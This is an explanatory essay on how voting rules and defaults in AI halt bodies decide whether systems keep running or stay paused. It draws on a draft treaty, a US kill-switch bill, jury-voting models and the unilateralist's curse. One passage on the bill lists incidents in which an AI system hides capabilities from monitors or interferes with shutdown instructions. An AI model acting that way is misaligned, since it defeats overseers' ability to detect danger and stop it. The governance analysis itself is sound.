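# How unanimity rules protect the default when AI systems are halted or resumed

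## What happens when a halt body cannot agree

A unanimity rule lets a group act only if no voting member votes against the proposal. States use such rules in military alliances and for tax policy, and negotiators could well choose one for a halt body. A halt body is a group of states, companies or officials with shared authority to stop the training or operation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems and to let it resume. Its default is whatever applies if it makes no decision. Under unanimity, a single member can keep the default in place by voting against any change.

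Suppose five governments have joint authority over an AI model, and their agreement sets a running default, meaning the model runs unless all five agree to stop it. Testers report a dangerous flaw, and four governments vote to stop the model. The fifth relies on the model for its hospitals and thinks the report is weak, so it votes no and the model keeps running.

Under a pause default, the model stays off unless the same five governments all agree to let it run. Engineers report that they have repaired the flaw, and four governments vote to switch the model on. The fifth thinks the report is weak and votes no, so the model stays off.

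Both votes went four to one, and both times the fifth government prevailed for reasons unrelated to its size or arguments. It was a holdout, a member whose refusal alone prevents a decision that the others would accept, and the default determined the effect of its refusal.

Psychologists also use "status quo bias" to describe people's habit of sticking with a familiar option when an unfamiliar one would serve them as well or better. A unanimity rule favors the default even when no member has this habit. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization*, a legal study from the years when the WTO had 148 members, attributes an "in-built preference for the status quo" to the structure of consensus decisions, where keeping the existing law is much easier than changing it. Similarly, if the default is to keep a model running, a single vote against halting will keep it running, even if all five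 members of the body have no attachment to the familiar. The two biases can combine, since a member who dislikes change is more likely to become the holdout, but they call for different remedies. Better evidence may persuade a hesitant member, but it doesn't change a rule that lets the last unconvinced member decide.

### What a halt stops, and why several parties share the power

"Halting" covers several acts. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes restrictions on training (building a model with large amounts of computing power), post-training (adjusting the model afterwards) and inference (running a finished model). An authority might cap the computing power of a training run, withdraw a deployed model from service, or switch off a data centre's chips, which stops everything running there. The paper notes that once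 developers have trained a dangerous model, limits on training matter less and the authority has to deal with inference.

A single agreement can set different defaults for existing models and new training runs. Existing models might keep running unless all members agree to withdraw them, while new training runs above a certain size might need every member's permission. One member could then block the withdrawal of any existing model as well as any new training run above that size.

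Governments would share the power to halt AI because a halt in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to carry on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority to halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, perhaps for decades. It names the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as candidates for that authority. In a coalition, each government would have to accept that the others might vote to shut down systems in its own territory.

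A veto removes that fear, which is much of its appeal. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review, says unanimity carries a low risk of exploitation, which makes states more willing to join, and leads to high compliance afterwards. However, it makes decisions slow. According to the review, around 35% of international organisations in the period after the Second World War used unanimity, compared with 45% for majority voting and 20% for weighted votes. Smaller organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to choose unanimity. A halt body of a few leading AI powers would be both small and concerned with security, so its founders may well choose it too.

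### How absence and abstention count

Under a unanimity rule, a single voting member can block a decision by voting against it, while under a consensus rule a member must be present and formally object. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses the consensus test, which the South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) traces to a footnote in the organisation's founding agreement.

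The difference matters when the fifth government is reluctant but would prefer not to be seen blocking. Under the WTO's test, a government has to attend and object to block a decision, so the decision passes if the fifth government stays silent or stays away. According to *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization*, the WTO does not apply its quorum, a majority of the membership, when it decides by consensus.

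In the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote, an abstention does not block a unanimous decision either. The treaty article in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) covers abstentions by members "present in person or represented". The effect of absence is less clear. According to EU Monitor's *Council decides by unanimity*, the Council cannot call a unanimity vote while a member state is missing, and a vote is invalid if half the members abstain.

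Yet in December 2023 an absence made a decision possible. The EU's national leaders, who meet in a separate institution called the European Council, wanted to open membership talks with Ukraine, and the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had threatened to block them. Orbán left the room at the suggestion of the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, so that the others could decide unanimously (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2023). The other 26 leaders did so, as EU rules allow unanimity with one leader absent (Euronews, 2023). Orbán could still say that he had not voted in favour. Scholz warned that the manoeuvre could not be a "universal solution".

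In the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), abstentions do not defeat a decision that requires unanimity as long as three-quarters of the member states vote in favour (*Article 29*). A five-member halt body with this rule would need four votes in favour, since three-quarters of five is 3.75. One government could abstain without blocking the decision, but two abstentions would block it even if nobody voted no.

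An abstention helps those who want to stop a system that runs by default, or start one that is paused by default. A drafter who makes abstention easy therefore makes either default easier to leave.

Abstention can also exempt a member from a decision. In EU foreign policy, a member that abstains with a formal declaration need not apply the decision, though it must not act against it. That clause would need care in a halt agreement, because the abstaining government might be the one whose territory holds the data centre.

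### Defaults that move and defaults that stay put

The five governments met only once in each version of the case. A real body would meet again, and what one member can do at the second meeting depends on whether the first decision changed the default.

Under a current-state default, the body's last decision stands until its members unanimously agree to change it. Suppose the body has five member governments and the model is running in January. Four want to stop it, but one refuses, so it keeps running. In March a serious incident persuades all five to stop it. By June engineers have repaired the fault and four governments want to restart the model, but a different government, the most cautious of the five, refuses, so it stays off. The same unanimity rule let the government keenest on the model keep it running in January and the government most afraid of it keep it off in June.

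With a fixed fallback, the members instead choose a state in advance, and the model returns to it when they cannot agree or a decision expires. If the fallback is for the model to run, the March decision might stop it for 90 days, after which it restarts unless all five members agree to extend the stop. If the fallback is for the model to stay stopped, the members might let it run for 90 days, after which it stops unless all five agree to renew the permission.

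| Arrangement | While the system runs, one holdout can | While the system is stopped, one holdout can |
|---|---|---|
| Current-state default | block a stop | block a restart |
| Fixed fallback: running | block a stop | block an extension, so that the system restarts on the expiry date |
| Fixed fallback: stopped | block a renewal, so that the system stops on the expiry date | block a restart |

A fixed fallback leaves the veto as strong as before, but only holdouts who want the fallback state ever have a lasting veto. They can always get that state by waiting, whereas a holdout who wants the opposite can only delay it until the expiry date by blocking any earlier change. That delay may still matter a great deal if the system is dangerous and its permission has two months left.

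The current-state default has another drawback. A government that expects trouble getting agreement to restart has a reason to refuse a stop it would otherwise support. Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, analyse this incentive in a model with two players and two alternatives, which for a halt body would be running and stopped. In each round, each player receives a new score, θ. A positive score means that the player prefers running in that round, a negative score means that it prefers a stop, and the size of the score measures how much it cares. If both players vote for the same alternative, they get it, and if they split, the alternative already in place continues. The outcome then becomes the starting point for the next round.

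In the last round there is no future to protect, so each player votes for running exactly when θ is above zero. One round earlier, today's result also matters for tomorrow, though only if the players disagree tomorrow, since an agreement would override any starting point. A player now votes for running when θ is above a threshold *c*:

*c* = −δ × (probability of disagreement next round) × (the player's average θ when they disagree)

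Here δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a member gives to the future. If δ is 0.9, the chance of disagreement is 0.4, and one member's score averages +5 when the two disagree, that member's threshold is −0.9 × 0.4 × 5, or −1.8. On a day when its score is −1, it would prefer to stop the system but votes to keep it running, because −1 is above the threshold. If the other member also wants a stop that day, the system runs against both members' current wishes. A cautious member whose score averages −5 in disagreements has a threshold of +1.8, so it votes against restarting the system even when it mildly favours a restart.

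The distortion can grow over more rounds. In the published version of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) show that sufficiently patient players can reach complete gridlock, in which they never agree to a change, even if their preferences are almost identical. In *Dynamic Pivotal Politics*, Dziuda and Loeper (2018) find that the polarising effect increases as an institution requires more consensus.

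With a fixed fallback, today's vote no longer determines tomorrow's starting point, so the thresholds return to zero and each member votes on the current merits. Dziuda and Loeper find that this raises the players' overall welfare under mild conditions, and they compare it to an automatic sunset clause, a time limit after which a measure ends unless legislators renew it. But a fixed fallback can also lose useful information, because members reveal how strongly they feel when a vote also settles the next starting point. The basic model also leaves out bargaining over conditions. Real governments could trade a stop for an inspection and a promised review date, which might calm the fear of never restarting. The case for fixing the fallback also doesn't settle whether it should be running or stopped.

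### Who can order a halt today

As of December 2026, no international body has standing power to order a halt to AI systems. On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, closed a special summit on AI safety in Barbados by asking states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight. The summit's call to action urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Agreements such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) exist only as drafts.

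Existing institutions assess evidence and hold talks. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 to weigh evidence and build agreement among states. Nighat Dad, who served on the panel, said that "the brakes" are in the hands of a few AI companies and their host governments (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to create a communication channel for AI incidents, through which they can exchange warnings and discuss risks. The announcement gave neither side a say over the other's systems. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) notes that an agreement President Trump reached with technology executives the same month relied mainly on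 self-regulation.

The UN Security Council comes closest to being a halt body, because its decisions bind all UN members. A halt would need nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China. Without a resolution, AI systems would keep running by default, so any one of the five could block a halt.

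## How to find the default in a draft rule

The Security Council's default is easy to state because the Council has made no rule on AI. Defaults are harder to find in a treaty written for AI, which may ban one activity, license another and let an official suspend a third. Each power can have a different default. Drafters rarely state these defaults, so the reader has to work them out from clauses on voting, appeals and expiry that may be several articles apart.

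### Four questions for each power

A power, for this purpose, is anything that lets someone stop, permit, extend or inspect AI activity. Take the powers in a text one at a time and ask:

1. What state holds today, before anyone uses the power? The answer should describe the AI system, because "the rule stays as it is" can mean that the system is running or that it is off.
2. Who must agree to change that state? Ask once about stopping and once about restarting, and search the rest of the text for vetoes.
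3. What holds while a challenge is pending? A company that appeals against a stop may have to keep its system off until the appeal ends, or it may be free to run it in the meantime.
4. What happens when a deadline passes? A stop may end by itself, or an unanswered request may count as refused. If there is no deadline, a body that never decides leaves things as they are.

A clause might read: "The council may, by unanimity, suspend a system for 90 days." The system runs today, every member must agree to suspend it, and it restarts after 90 days. The clause does not answer the third question, and a drafter should fix that. If "authorise" replaces "suspend", the other answers reverse, so the system is off today, every member must agree to start it, and it stops after 90 days.

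### A draft treaty with several defaults

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, which makes it a good text to practise on. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, published it in November 2025. Their treaty would stop states from developing AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, while letting people keep using existing models. Scher and his colleagues describe its numbers as best guesses and leave many details to annexes that negotiators would have to write.

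An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the treaty and appoints the Director-General, who runs a technical body beneath it. Article III gives each government two kinds of veto. The council makes its own decisions by consensus, so both governments have to agree. The technical body makes decisions without them, but either government can veto those decisions.

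Both rules let one government hold out against the rest. But if the governments do nothing, a proposal before the council fails, while a decision by the technical body stands.

Article III also includes a default clause for council decisions: "If consensus cannot be reached, the proposed changes are not adopted." The clause protects the existing rule, and whether that keeps AI on or off depends on which power is at issue.

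| Power in the draft treaty | State if nobody decides | What one council government can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the largest training runs | Stopped, with no end date | Keep the ban |
| Permission for medium-sized runs | Stopped until inspectors from both countries approve | Keep a run from starting |
| Pause order for a run under way | Running until the technical body orders a pause | Veto the pause, or veto a later restart |
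| Emergency change to a limit | New limit for thirty days, then the old one | End the change by refusing to extend it |
| Inspection of a suspected site | No inspection | Block the inspection, even of its own site |

### The training ban

The treaty measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual calculations a computer performs. Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. The ban has no end date, and lifting it takes an amendment that both governments must agree to. If one government wants to end the ban and the other refuses, the ban continues. A review conference meets every three years, but the ban does not depend on its outcome. This is a pause default, and the more cautious government prevails unless there is a withdrawal from the treaty.

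Scher and colleagues chose consensus with this in mind. They write that it makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures" to relax the limits. They expect that making superintelligence safe could take decades, and in that time one government or the other would often find the ban too burdensome. Under their rule, that government would have to persuade the other to relax it.

The same rule protects the limit from being lowered, and a fixed limit can become weaker with time. The paper cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued for two years, a run just under 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computing at the start. For comparison, the paper puts the training of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025, at about four and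 five times the limit. After two years, the treaty's unchanged limit would permit far more capable systems, and a government that welcomed this could refuse to lower it.

Scher and colleagues recognise this problem. Their treaty restricts research that would bring such efficiency gains. Because treaties that are hard to amend need other ways to become stricter, it also lets the technical body adjust the thresholds without an amendment. However, the articles describe this power inconsistently. Article III has the technical body propose changes, while Articles IV and XIV let it modify the thresholds subject to a veto. A higher limit might therefore need both governments' approval under Article III, but under Articles IV and XIV it would take effect unless one of them objected. Scher and colleagues' argument about short-term pressure favours the Article III reading. A drafter who wants limits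 to loosen only after a vote in favour should state that rule once and have the other articles refer to it.

The technical body can also exempt particular activities from the ban, such as medical technology or safety evaluations. Either government can veto an exemption, so here again one government's refusal keeps large runs banned.

### Runs that need permission

A developer needs permission to train a model using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would reach the lower figure in about a week and the upper one in about two years. The developer's government must report the run in advance and give the technical body the training code and access to the data. Inspectors representing the United States and China, who must be on site, then have to approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes.

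They have no deadline to answer, so an inspector who never replies has the same effect as one who refuses. The requirement also covers every country that joins. If Brazil joined, a laboratory in São Paulo would need American and Chinese signatures, but Brazil would have no seat on the council unless the council expanded.

Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. The treaty therefore has a running default for runs below that threshold and a pause default for medium-sized runs above it.

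The rules on chip sales show why a reader should not rely on a provision's label. Article V requires fourteen days' notice of any transfer of AI chips, and the technical body must approve it before the chips move. Article VI gives sales between member states a "presumption of approval", which sounds like a running default, but officials apply that presumption only when they decide, and the chips stay where they are until then.

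### Pause orders

Once the inspectors approve a medium-sized run, it continues unless someone stops it. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body can order a pause until it considers the run safe. The veto in Article III covers the technical body's decisions, including this one, although Article IV read alone might suggest that no government could interfere. China could therefore veto a pause on a Chinese run, and the United States could do the same for an American one.

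The technical body also decides whether the run can resume, so either government can veto that too. One government alone can therefore keep the run going before a pause and keep it stopped afterwards. This is a current-state default, and it creates the incentive Dziuda and Loeper describe to resist a first pause.

That reading holds only if a veto has to come early. The treaty sets no deadline for a veto and leaves open whether a pause holds while a government considers one. Suppose the technical body pauses a run on 1 March and China vetoes the order on 1 June. If a late veto counts, the run restarts over American objections, and a single government can end any pause whenever it likes. In practice, the default would be that the run continues. If a veto counts only within a fixed period, such as 48 hours after the order, the pause stands and the United States can keep the run halted.

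Other stops in the treaty need no prior order for the particular run. A government that discovers a run above the permitted size must halt and report it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. Chip owners must also power off their hardware when the technical body concludes that it cannot verify what the chips are doing. Uncertainty about chip use can therefore require a shutdown, but a run that merely looks worrying continues until the technical body acts.

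### Emergency changes that lapse

When inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research, without waiting for the two governments to negotiate. To last beyond thirty days, the change needs the council's approval, which either government can refuse. If one does, the old limit returns.

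Whether the old limit allows a run depends on the case. Suppose the Director-General lowers the ban threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, and a laboratory wants to do a run of 5 × 10²³. The run is illegal for thirty days. China then refuses to extend the change, so the threshold returns to 10²⁴, but a run of this size still needs written approval from both countries' inspectors. The American inspectors can block the run by refusing.

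Now suppose that the Director-General instead lowers the threshold for permission from 10²² to 10²¹ FLOP, and the laboratory wants to do a run of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. For thirty days, the laboratory needs permission to start. China again refuses to extend the change, so on the thirty-first day the laboratory can start without permission, and the United States cannot prevent it. China's refusal and the thirty-day limit were the same in both cases, but the first measure gave way to a pause default and the second to a running default. To judge a temporary measure, a reader has to apply the four questions again to the rule that returns when the measure expires.

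The emergency change may also be open to veto during its thirty days. The general veto over the technical body has no exception for emergencies, and Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that any council member can veto the body's rapid decisions. A government might therefore be able to cancel an emergency limit on its first day. If the purpose is to guarantee thirty days for investigation, the clause should rule out a veto during that time.

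### Inspections that a suspect can block

The treaty lets governments ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site where they suspect a violation. The council must approve the inspection by consensus, so the default is that inspectors stay out. If the council approves, the host country has to grant access within 24 hours.

The treaty does not require a council member to stand aside when it is the suspect, so the United States could refuse consent to an inspection of an American data centre, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. A country outside the council cannot do this, but it can reject proposed inspectors, because both the inspected government and the government that requested the visit must approve them. The technical body keeps lists of approved inspectors, which should limit how long a reluctant host can delay an inspection by rejecting names.

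The council also decides whether a country has violated the agreement. If that ruling counts as one of its "proactive" decisions, an accused council member can block it.

If one government blocks an inspection, the other can still use its own satellites and intelligence services, and the treaty gives both countries access to everything the technical body learns. Article XII also allows a state with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence to take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, ranging from sabotage by cyberattack to military strikes on data centres. These actions do not need the council's consent. The council reviews them afterwards, and a council member that had carried out a strike might be able to block a finding against itself.

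Requiring consensus makes the mildest way of settling a suspicion harder to use than the most dangerous one, which is a serious flaw in a treaty meant for governments that distrust each other. Excluding the suspected government from the vote on its own site would reduce the problem, but with only two members on the council, the accuser would then decide alone.

### When one authority decides

If a single official has the power to halt, there can be no holdout. The rule still has a default, and a reader can find it with the same four questions.

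The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill the U.S. House of Representatives received on 23 July 2026, would give such a power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It covers systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary could order a company to take proportionate action, up to shutting the system down. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order.

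The system runs until the Secretary orders otherwise, and the Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include a system hiding a capability from its monitors, interfering with an instruction to shut down, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least ten people. The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing. If testers found a dangerous flaw before it had caused trouble elsewhere, as in the case of the five governments, their report alone would not allow the Secretary to issue an order.

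After an order, the default changes. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, though the bill does not specify whether the order stays in force during the court's review. The bill sets no expiry date for the order and no test for when the company may switch the system back on.

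If the Secretary does nothing, the system therefore keeps running until there is an order and stays stopped after one. This is a current-state default with one decision-maker. The bill removes the risk that a colleague's veto will block an urgent stop, but a safe system could stay off because a busy official never reviews the order.

Rules for halting AI systems often lack a rule for restarting them. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none gave a complete account of when operation may resume.

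Perez also describes a stop imposed by one authority. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The company disputed the order, arguing that the security weakness behind it was narrow and already known, but the models stayed off meanwhile. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the weakness. The stop took effect at once because no second government had to agree to it, but the restart took nineteen days.

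### A stop that ends by itself

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a rule under which a stop would begin and end without any official deciding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for AI companies to slow down but stressed that this "does not mean halting model training". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. He still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

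One of the five principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. A company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to develop the next one. The wait would last 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a technology newsletter. It would start and end automatically. If the regulator did nothing, the model would be barred from AI research for that period and could then be used to develop its successor.

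The proposal is thus a temporary stop that ends by default. The waiting period gives evaluators time to find a problem, but somebody must act on their findings before it ends. To allow this, Amodei would give the government a separate power to block risky training. The default is again to continue, since training goes ahead unless the government steps in.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to research how to make future models more capable. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

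The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of the 60 to 90 days proposed for the law would add 360 to 540. The longer period gives a government much more time to notice a danger, but under either version, if the government has not acted by the last day, the model is free to build the next one.

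## How often one holdout decides the outcome

When four governments vote to stop a flawed model and the fifth keeps it running, the fifth may have misread the evidence. A holdout can therefore occur even if no member has a selfish reason to refuse. How often honest mistakes produce one depends on the number of members and how often each is wrong.

Suppose a proposal is sound, and each member has a chance *e* of wrongly objecting to it. A given member then lets it through with probability 1 − *e*. If the members judge independently, all *n* of them let it through with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one objection is:

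1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each member errs 10% of the time, a sound proposal meets at least one objection 19% of the time in a body of two, 41% in a body of five and 94% in a body of 27, the number of EU member states. Wrongful blocks fall to 10% only if each member errs no more than about 2% of the time in a body of five, or about 0.4% in a body of 27.

The formula applies to any decision that needs unanimity, whether to halt a system, extend a halt or restart.

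### Five members under different rules

Suppose a system runs by default, and each of five members votes to halt it with probability 0.8 if it is dangerous and 0.1 if it is safe.

Under unanimity, all five members must vote correctly to halt a dangerous system. Each member is right 80% of the time, so the chance of a halt is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the system keeps running about two times in three. A majority rule needs only three correct votes, which raises the chance of a halt to 94% (20% for exactly three correct votes, 41% for four and 33% for five). If any one member can order a halt, the system keeps running only when all five miss the danger, which happens about three times in ten thousand.

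| Votes needed to halt | Chance of halting a dangerous system | Chance of halting a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 0.001% |
| Four | 74% | 0.05% |
| Three | 94% | 0.9% |
| Any one | over 99.9% | 41% |

The biggest gain comes from requiring four votes instead of all five. This more than doubles the chance of stopping a dangerous system, and the chance of stopping a safe one stays very small.

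If the default is reversed, the system stays off unless the members agree to run it. Assuming they judge as before, each votes to run a safe system with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.2. Under unanimity, the body restarts a safe system 59% of the time and a dangerous one 0.03% of the time. Requiring only a majority raises those rates to 99% and 6%.

Requiring unanimity to run a system has the same effect as letting any one member halt it. Both rules keep a safe system off 41% of the time. When five members vote by simple majority, the default makes no difference, because the vote cannot tie and the same majority wins whether the chair asks to run the system or to halt it. The default matters more the further a rule moves from a simple majority.

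Unanimity also becomes less likely as the council grows. With the same error rates, a council of two would halt a dangerous system 64% of the time under a running default and restart a safe one 81% of the time under a pause default. A council of 27 would do so 0.2% and 6% of the time, respectively. If it decided by majority vote instead, the council of 27 would halt the dangerous system more than 99.9% of the time.

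A body can vote again after a failed vote. If members made independent judgments each time, three meetings would raise the chance of stopping the dangerous system from 33% to 70%, and of restarting the safe one from 59% to 93%. But a government that misread a report in January will probably read it the same way in February, so a second vote helps mainly when there is new evidence. If the default is to keep the system running, the dangerous system also runs between meetings.

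### When members do not judge independently

These figures apply when members judge independently, which governments that all rely on one testing laboratory do not do. Suppose the laboratory detects a danger 80% of the time and all five members follow its report. Each member still votes to halt a dangerous system with probability 0.8, but they are all right or all wrong together, so the body halts it 80% of the time under any voting rule. If they follow the laboratory in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, the body halts the dangerous system 56% of the time under unanimity and 87% under majority rule.

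When members share information, a unanimity rule obstructs fewer decisions but loses much of its protection against false alarms. If the laboratory wrongly reports that a safe system is dangerous 10% of the time and every member believes it, a unanimous body stops the safe system 10% of the time, rather than the 0.001% expected if members erred independently. Separate assessments preserve that protection and let a majority outvote members who are mistaken, but they give a unanimous body more chances to stall unless members compare their findings before voting.

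Shared interests have a similar effect. If two allies always vote together, five members cast only four independent votes, and unanimity halts a dangerous system 41% of the time. If one government always refuses because its own company runs the system, its *e* is 100%, and unanimity never halts the system, however careful the other members are. A majority rule would still halt it 82% of the time, because it needs only three of the other four members.

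An outside power might also have captured the whole group. A captured panel of judges is hardest to tell from an honest one when every judge agrees, so a unanimous vote to convict is not trustworthy evidence of guilt. *When Consensus Acquits*, a paper on collective verdicts, derives a rule that acquits in that case and convicts when there is minimal dissent, and it gives the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as an example. A halt body whose members all depend on one company or one powerful state would also have reason to doubt its own unanimity.

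### The unilateralist's curse and its mirror image

When any one of five members can halt a system, false alarms stop a safe system 41% of the time. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. If each member of a group can take an action alone, the group will take it too often, even if everyone wants only the common good. This is because the most optimistic member decides, and has probably overestimated the benefits.

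In their model, each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and the agent acts if the estimate is positive. If an action is harmful and each of *N* agents has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This is the blocking formula with action in place of objection. In one of their examples, the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so *p* is about 16%. With four agents, the chance that at least one takes the harmful action is about 50%.

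The unilateralist's curse gives governments a reason to create a halt body. Without a halt body, any of five governments could run a dangerous system on its own territory. If each independently had a 20% chance of wrongly judging the system safe, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would run it. Requiring all five to agree would reduce the chance of the system being run to 0.03%.

A unanimity requirement lets one member block something that needs everyone's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and show that it is mathematically the same problem as when any one member can act alone, with the sign reversed. When every member has a veto, the decision rests with the member who has the lowest opinion of the proposal, and that member has probably underestimated its value. The paper illustrates spoiling with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld offers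 to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr stays in the underworld. It also cites vetoes in the UN Security Council, some of which may reflect honest disagreement about the common good.

One remedy they suggest is a majority vote, which in effect follows the middle estimate and so is less sensitive to extreme ones. It also reduces bias across the group, as long as the members' biases are at least partly independent. Another is for each member to allow for the curse. In a version of the model where each agent knows how many others could act, two agents do best if they act only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, on a scale where the typical error is 1. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that the curse afflicts only people who fail to take it into account.

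A member with a veto can make the same correction. Before blocking a halt, it should imagine that all its colleagues favour the halt and ask whether its own doubts are still convincing. This is sensible for one member but can go wrong when every member does it.

### Voting against one's own evidence

In the five-member example, the system keeps running unless all five vote to halt it. Suppose one member's evidence suggests that the system is safe. That member's vote changes the outcome only if the other four vote to halt, so the member considers what to believe if they do.

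Suppose the system initially seemed as likely to be dangerous as safe. A member is eight times as likely to vote for a halt when the system is dangerous (0.8 against 0.1), so four such votes raise the odds of danger to 8⁴, or 4,096 to 1. The doubtful member's own evidence is 4.5 times as likely if the system is safe (0.9 against 0.2), which lowers the odds to about 910 to 1, so it should still vote to halt.

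Game theorists call this strategic voting. The other four can reason in the same way, but if everyone votes to halt whatever their evidence, the votes carry no information and nobody has a reason to defer to them. The members reach an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own vote, when those with evidence of danger always vote to halt and those with evidence of safety sometimes do. If the members consider both kinds of error equally bad, those with evidence of safety vote to halt 59% of the time.

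Unanimity then stops a dangerous system 65% of the time, up from 33%, but it also stops a safe system 10% of the time, up from 0.001%. A simple majority stops a dangerous system 94% of the time and a safe one 0.9% of the time. Under majority rule, these members do best by voting on their own evidence.

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made this argument about juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Under unanimity, a juror's vote to acquit matters only if all the others vote to convict, so some jurors convict despite their doubts. In their model, as the jury grows, the chance of a mistaken verdict falls towards zero under every rule they consider except unanimity. They also give an example with a fixed jury size in which unanimity convicts innocent defendants more often than majority rule does, although people usually defend the unanimous jury as protection for the innocent.

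The same problem arises when the default is a pause. A member with evidence of danger changes the outcome by voting against a restart only when the other four vote to run the system. In that case the odds are about 51 to 1 that the system is safe, so the member has reason to vote with them. In the equilibrium, members with evidence of danger vote to run the system 45% of the time. The body then restarts a dangerous system 5.6% of the time, compared with 0.03% if all members voted according to their own evidence. This is barely safer than majority rule, which restarts a dangerous system 5.8% of the time. Unanimity also restarts a safe system only 75% of the time, compared with 99% under majority rule.

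The result depends on treating the two errors as equally bad. A member that considers a dangerous restart more than 51 times as bad as keeping a safe system off should vote on its own evidence if the others do. Some governments may well think so about a system that could kill millions of people.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) replies that these models omit two features of real trials. Jurors can talk before they vote, and a jury that cannot agree produces a mistrial, not an acquittal. When a mistrial is possible, a juror's vote also matters if all the others vote to acquit, because a lone vote to convict would prevent the acquittal. That gives jurors who doubt the defendant's guilt a reason to vote honestly. For each feature, Coughlan finds conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

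The mistrial argument does not carry over easily to AI. A court can leave a verdict open while it arranges a new trial, but an AI system has to be on or off while the halt body prepares another vote.

The argument about communication applies better here. If the five members share their evidence honestly and want the same outcome, they will all favour a halt whenever at least three of them have evidence of danger. Unanimity and majority rule then give the same results, halting a dangerous system 94% of the time and a safe one 0.9% of the time.

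Governments with different interests may not share honestly. Coughlan himself later showed that, in the standard jury model, members do not share all their evidence truthfully when they might still disagree after hearing all of it. In *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013) change the model's assumptions about how pieces of evidence fit together and find that members can still share honestly despite such conflicts. Feddersen said in Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002) that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion "as well as some people have thought".

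### A ballot with a separate veto

Part of the problem is that under ordinary unanimity, a member with mild doubts has to either support the proposal or block it. *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) proposes a ballot with three options: yes, no and veto. A proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody uses the veto. A government with weak evidence against a halt can then vote no without blocking it, but can still veto the halt if a vital interest is at stake.

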